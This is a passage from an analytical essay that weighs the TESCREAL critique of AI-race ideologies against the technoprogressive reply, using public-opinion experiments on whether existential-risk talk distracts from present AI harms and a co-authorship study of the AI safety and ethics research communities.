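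His remark is decent evidence that hardly anyone in his circles identifies as a cosmist. It does not refute the claim about ancestry, since Goertzel, who wrote the cosmist manifesto, once worked at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Torres would add that people can hold cosmist beliefs without using the name, and calls cosmism nearly identical to longtermism except that longtermism has a more explicit ethical basis. But if the two are so similar, it is harder to see why a complete explanation of the AI race needs cosmism as a separate item. Goertzel helped popularise the term "AGI", but he co-edited his book on the subject three years before the manifesto appeared, so his importance to the field may owe little to cosmist doctrine.

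Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. He also blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement on Gebru and Torres's habit of attacking their critics on social media. Torres replied that the concept is new and increasingly used, that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a powerful and often racist movement is a good reason to be upset. This reply answers the complaint about tone but does not address the missing strands. Torres's later challenge to explain the AI race without the seven ideologies does not address them either, because other causes could also have contributed.

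### Torres's best reply

Torres's stronger answer to the charge of false grouping is that the same leading figures appear in several of the TESCREAL movements. Yudkowsky took part in the extropian movement, founded rationalism, and set up the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel. Toby Ord wrote a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom and took a post at Bostrom's institute before co-founding effective altruism. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was an early effective altruist whom Kurzweil and Yudkowsky inspired to work on AI. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has also put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research.

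People like these make it very hard to maintain that the philosophies exclude one another, and they matter most to an account of who launched the AI race. But Torres chose them because they are prominent and connected, so they cannot show how much the beliefs of ordinary members overlap. Some of the links are also weak. Yudkowsky influenced Altman, for example, but that does not make Altman a rationalist.

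Torres pictures the ideologies as places on a wall map, distinct from close up but a single cluster from across the room, with Gebru and Torres on the far side of the map. Who ends up close together depends on what the map measures. Torres's map measures attitudes to a posthuman future, on which Hughes and Thiel may well be close. The IEET's has separate dimensions for cultural politics, economic politics and the politics of technology. Hughes, a democratic socialist, and Thiel, a libertarian billionaire, are near opposite ends of the economic dimension.

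Torres's recent definitions partly recognise this. In Truthdig in 2023, the backbone of the bundle was transhumanism without qualification, but the article of July 2026 describes its core as "a libertarian version of transhumanism". A TESCREAList must now also believe that we ought to create a posthuman species. The technoprogressives who met in Paris asked for longer lives, freedom to use enhancements and fair access to them, but their declaration does not make creating a posthuman species a duty, so someone could sign it without meeting Torres's definition of a TESCREAList. However, the 2026 article also defines transhumanism itself as the idea that we should re-engineer humanity into one or more posthuman species, and calls all of it eugenics. Sennesh and Hughes think transhumanism is about what people should be free to do, so on Torres's definition they are either not transhumanists or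 still accused of eugenics.

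## What each side says the other costs

Each side also accuses the other of doing political damage. Gebru and Torres say that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from AI's current harms and helps companies evade accountability. Sennesh and Hughes say that "wholesale condemnation" of futurist ideas has "cast a pall" over thinking about humanity's future, just when the left needs to deal with emerging technologies. Both claims are about cause and effect, so evidence could settle them. Researchers have tested part of the first, but apparently nobody has tested the second.

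### Common ground

The two sides have a good deal in common. Sennesh and Hughes wrote that they shared some of the critics' objections to the ideologies and "certainly" their objections to the elites. Hughes's later programme, IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, published after the 2024 US election, calls for antitrust action against technology monopolies and "oligarchs". It also argues that the public deserves a say in how large language models work and a share of the profits, because billions of people's work went into them. Hughes wants privacy laws and algorithmic transparency, thinks the European Union's AI rules are a good start, and would experiment with public ownership of the most powerful models.

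Gebru made similar proposals at the Truthdig event. She wanted companies to prove that they had not trained their systems on stolen data and to use people's data only if those people opt in. She also wanted to make it harder for companies to exploit workers. She thought ordinary regulators could enforce such rules, because AI companies are ordinary corporations.

Hughes lists AGI among the "moonshot opportunities" for government science policy, along with reversing ageing and exploring space, and cites AI risk as one reason for stronger international institutions. Gebru and Torres don't want anyone to build AGI. Public ownership would not remove their objection that nobody can test such a system for safety.

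The user who posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it worth sharing but too harsh on effective altruism and longtermism. The user said it repeated a common beginner's criticism, that effective altruists do not care about social change, and assumed that every longtermist holds the strongest form of the view with no uncertainty. If so, Sennesh and Hughes treated longtermism the way they accused Gebru and Torres of treating transhumanism. Torres does distinguish between forms of longtermism, saying in an interview with Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* that moderate longtermists consider the far future a key priority and radical ones consider it *the* key priority.

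### The distraction claim

Gebru made the distraction argument before the IEET essay appeared. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. They replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but complained of hype that "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

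Gebru gave examples at the Truthdig event. CNN had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who now warns of extinction, about her concerns over language models, and she said he called them minuscule compared with his own. She also said that OpenAI had asked the US Congress for regulation, then talked of leaving the EU when the EU regulated. She thought longtermism gave Elon Musk a reason to regard racial discrimination in his factory as a small matter compared with saving humanity.

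Hinton's remark, as Gebru reports it, belittles present harms, but none of these examples shows that talk about extinction led a regulator to drop a case or a funder to withdraw a grant. Torres's own account of longtermism's appeal also weakens the causal claim. Torres told Midlane that longtermism gives billionaires a moral excuse for "what they want to do anyway", which is to ignore the poor and pursue their own projects. If they would do it anyway, removing the excuse might not change much.

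*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) broke the argument into steps. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from current harms. For this to be true, hype and investment must have risen, the talk must have caused the rise, and the rise must have made people less likely to address current harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubted the second step, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. They also noted that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

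### An experiment on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

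Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third studies also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings compared with the control group:

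| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant. The negative estimate, a drop in perceived impact in the second study, just misses the threshold. It is the only sign of distraction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more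 likely to cause them.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. Hoes concluded, as quoted by the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

The experiment could not test the effects of years of such coverage, and it provides little evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every harm highly, but foundations have fixed budgets and legislatures have limited time, so both could neglect present harms even if the public stayed worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise takes the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

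Warnings of extinction first got wide coverage in 2023, and the evidence from that year is mixed on whether they drew attention and money away from AI ethics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of US$1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of US$1.1 million in August 2023. AI ethics clearly still received money and attention that year, though it might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

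### Two research communities

Gebru works in AI ethics, a research community concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, labour abuse and concentrated power. Whether AI ethics competes with AI safety for money and attention depends partly on how separate the two communities are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation using co-authorship. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

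The researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-author connections, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the camp labels at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps.

The divide is real, but some of these figures make it look deeper than it is. With random labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Of the authors on the map, 51% had used keywords from both lists, in one paper or across several.

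Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one of the tensions behind the split and decline to judge it. Their data could not settle it, because two communities that rarely work together may compete for the same grants or have separate funders. The sample contains 2,874 papers that used only safety keywords and 2,959 that used only ethics keywords, so safety did not dominate at these conferences. But that balance partly reflects the choice of conferences, since two of the twelve specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

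### Is there a pall?

Sennesh and Hughes published their essay about three months after Torres's thread, so the acronym can hardly have changed the left's thinking by then. Their claim is more plausible as a prediction, or as a complaint about an older left-wing hostility to futurism that the acronym reinforced.

The critics support some kinds of thinking about the future. At the Truthdig event, Torres called for "long-term thinking" about climate change and nuclear waste and distinguished this from longtermism, while Gebru pointed to the many cultures that have tried to protect nature for later generations. In the interview with Midlane, Torres granted that longtermism may have made concern for the distant future more respectable. But Torres also said of human life, "I like the way things are", and wanted to preserve it, which offers little encouragement to people who hope for public research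 into reversing ageing.

No study appears to have tested whether the critique has cast a pall, meaning that people on the left have avoided a subject because of it. A researcher could count articles on longevity or space in left-wing magazines before and after 2023, and ask editors what they turned down and why. Or they could copy Hoes and Gilardi's design, giving left-wing readers an article about TESCREAL and seeing whether their support for publicly funded ageing research falls.

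The closest thing to evidence is journalism about the left's neglect of AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who complained that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. It also cites pieces in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 that describe chatbots as mere predictors or recyclers of text. But Transformer traces this attitude mainly to Bender and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and adds that the technology industry lost credibility by promoting cryptocurrency. Gebru, one of the two TESCREAL critics, co-wrote that paper, so she did help to shape the left's view of AI, but through an argument about what language models can do, published two years before the acronym appeared. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, also thinks the left's instinct to dismiss AI is a political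 liability and wants it to offer a vision of "what the world can be". That is consistent with Sennesh and Hughes's view, but it is not evidence that the TESCREAL critique caused the problem.

Senator Bernie Sanders is a prominent counterexample. On 29 April 2026 he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss the danger of uncontrolled AI, and a writer in Common Dreams praised him for putting superintelligence "inside progressive politics". LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* attacks him from the left for this interest, so the subject is contested on the left but hardly taboo. Sanders has also taken up job losses and data privacy, so his fear of superintelligence has evidently not distracted him from either.

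The distraction argument can also apply to the critics' own alarm about posthumans. One question for Sennesh and Hughes's Bungacast interview was based on the premise that worrying about a transhumanist future is a mistake while today's technologies need attention.

### The critique reaches policymakers

By late 2026 supporters of the critique were trying to influence legislation. On 17 September, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) urged people who work on technology policy to take the beliefs behind the AI race seriously. She had thought them too strange to be worth debating until 2025, when she concluded that "the kooks are now in power". She described an "AI cult" whose ultimate aim is to automate away human labour and autonomy and replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. Some of her peers in civil society had told her that the acronym TESCREAL put them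 off, and she was happy to use other terms.

Maréchal also reports a chilling effect. She says political and media elites avoid discussing these worldviews, which leads policy staff to assume that the worldviews cannot matter much. Like Sennesh and Hughes, she offers her own impression as evidence.

Her article also shows how the critique might cast suspicion on policies Hughes supports. She says mainstream debate wrongly treats several conclusions that rest on these beliefs as settled, including that AI will bring huge changes to work and the economy to which people "can only adapt". Hughes rejects the fatalism but accepts the forecast, and his case for a universal basic income depends on it. A legislator who saw the forecast as cult doctrine might dismiss the basic income too.

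Torres also has plans for Congress. On 9 November, after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, Torres (2026) wrote in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* of founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". Torres thought young progressives entering the House and Senate would be open to hearing about the "dangerous ideologies" behind the AI race. The institute had no name or website yet and was looking for money, so it is too early to say what effect it will have. If it takes up the rules on data and labour that Gebru proposed in 2023, Hughes could support most of them.
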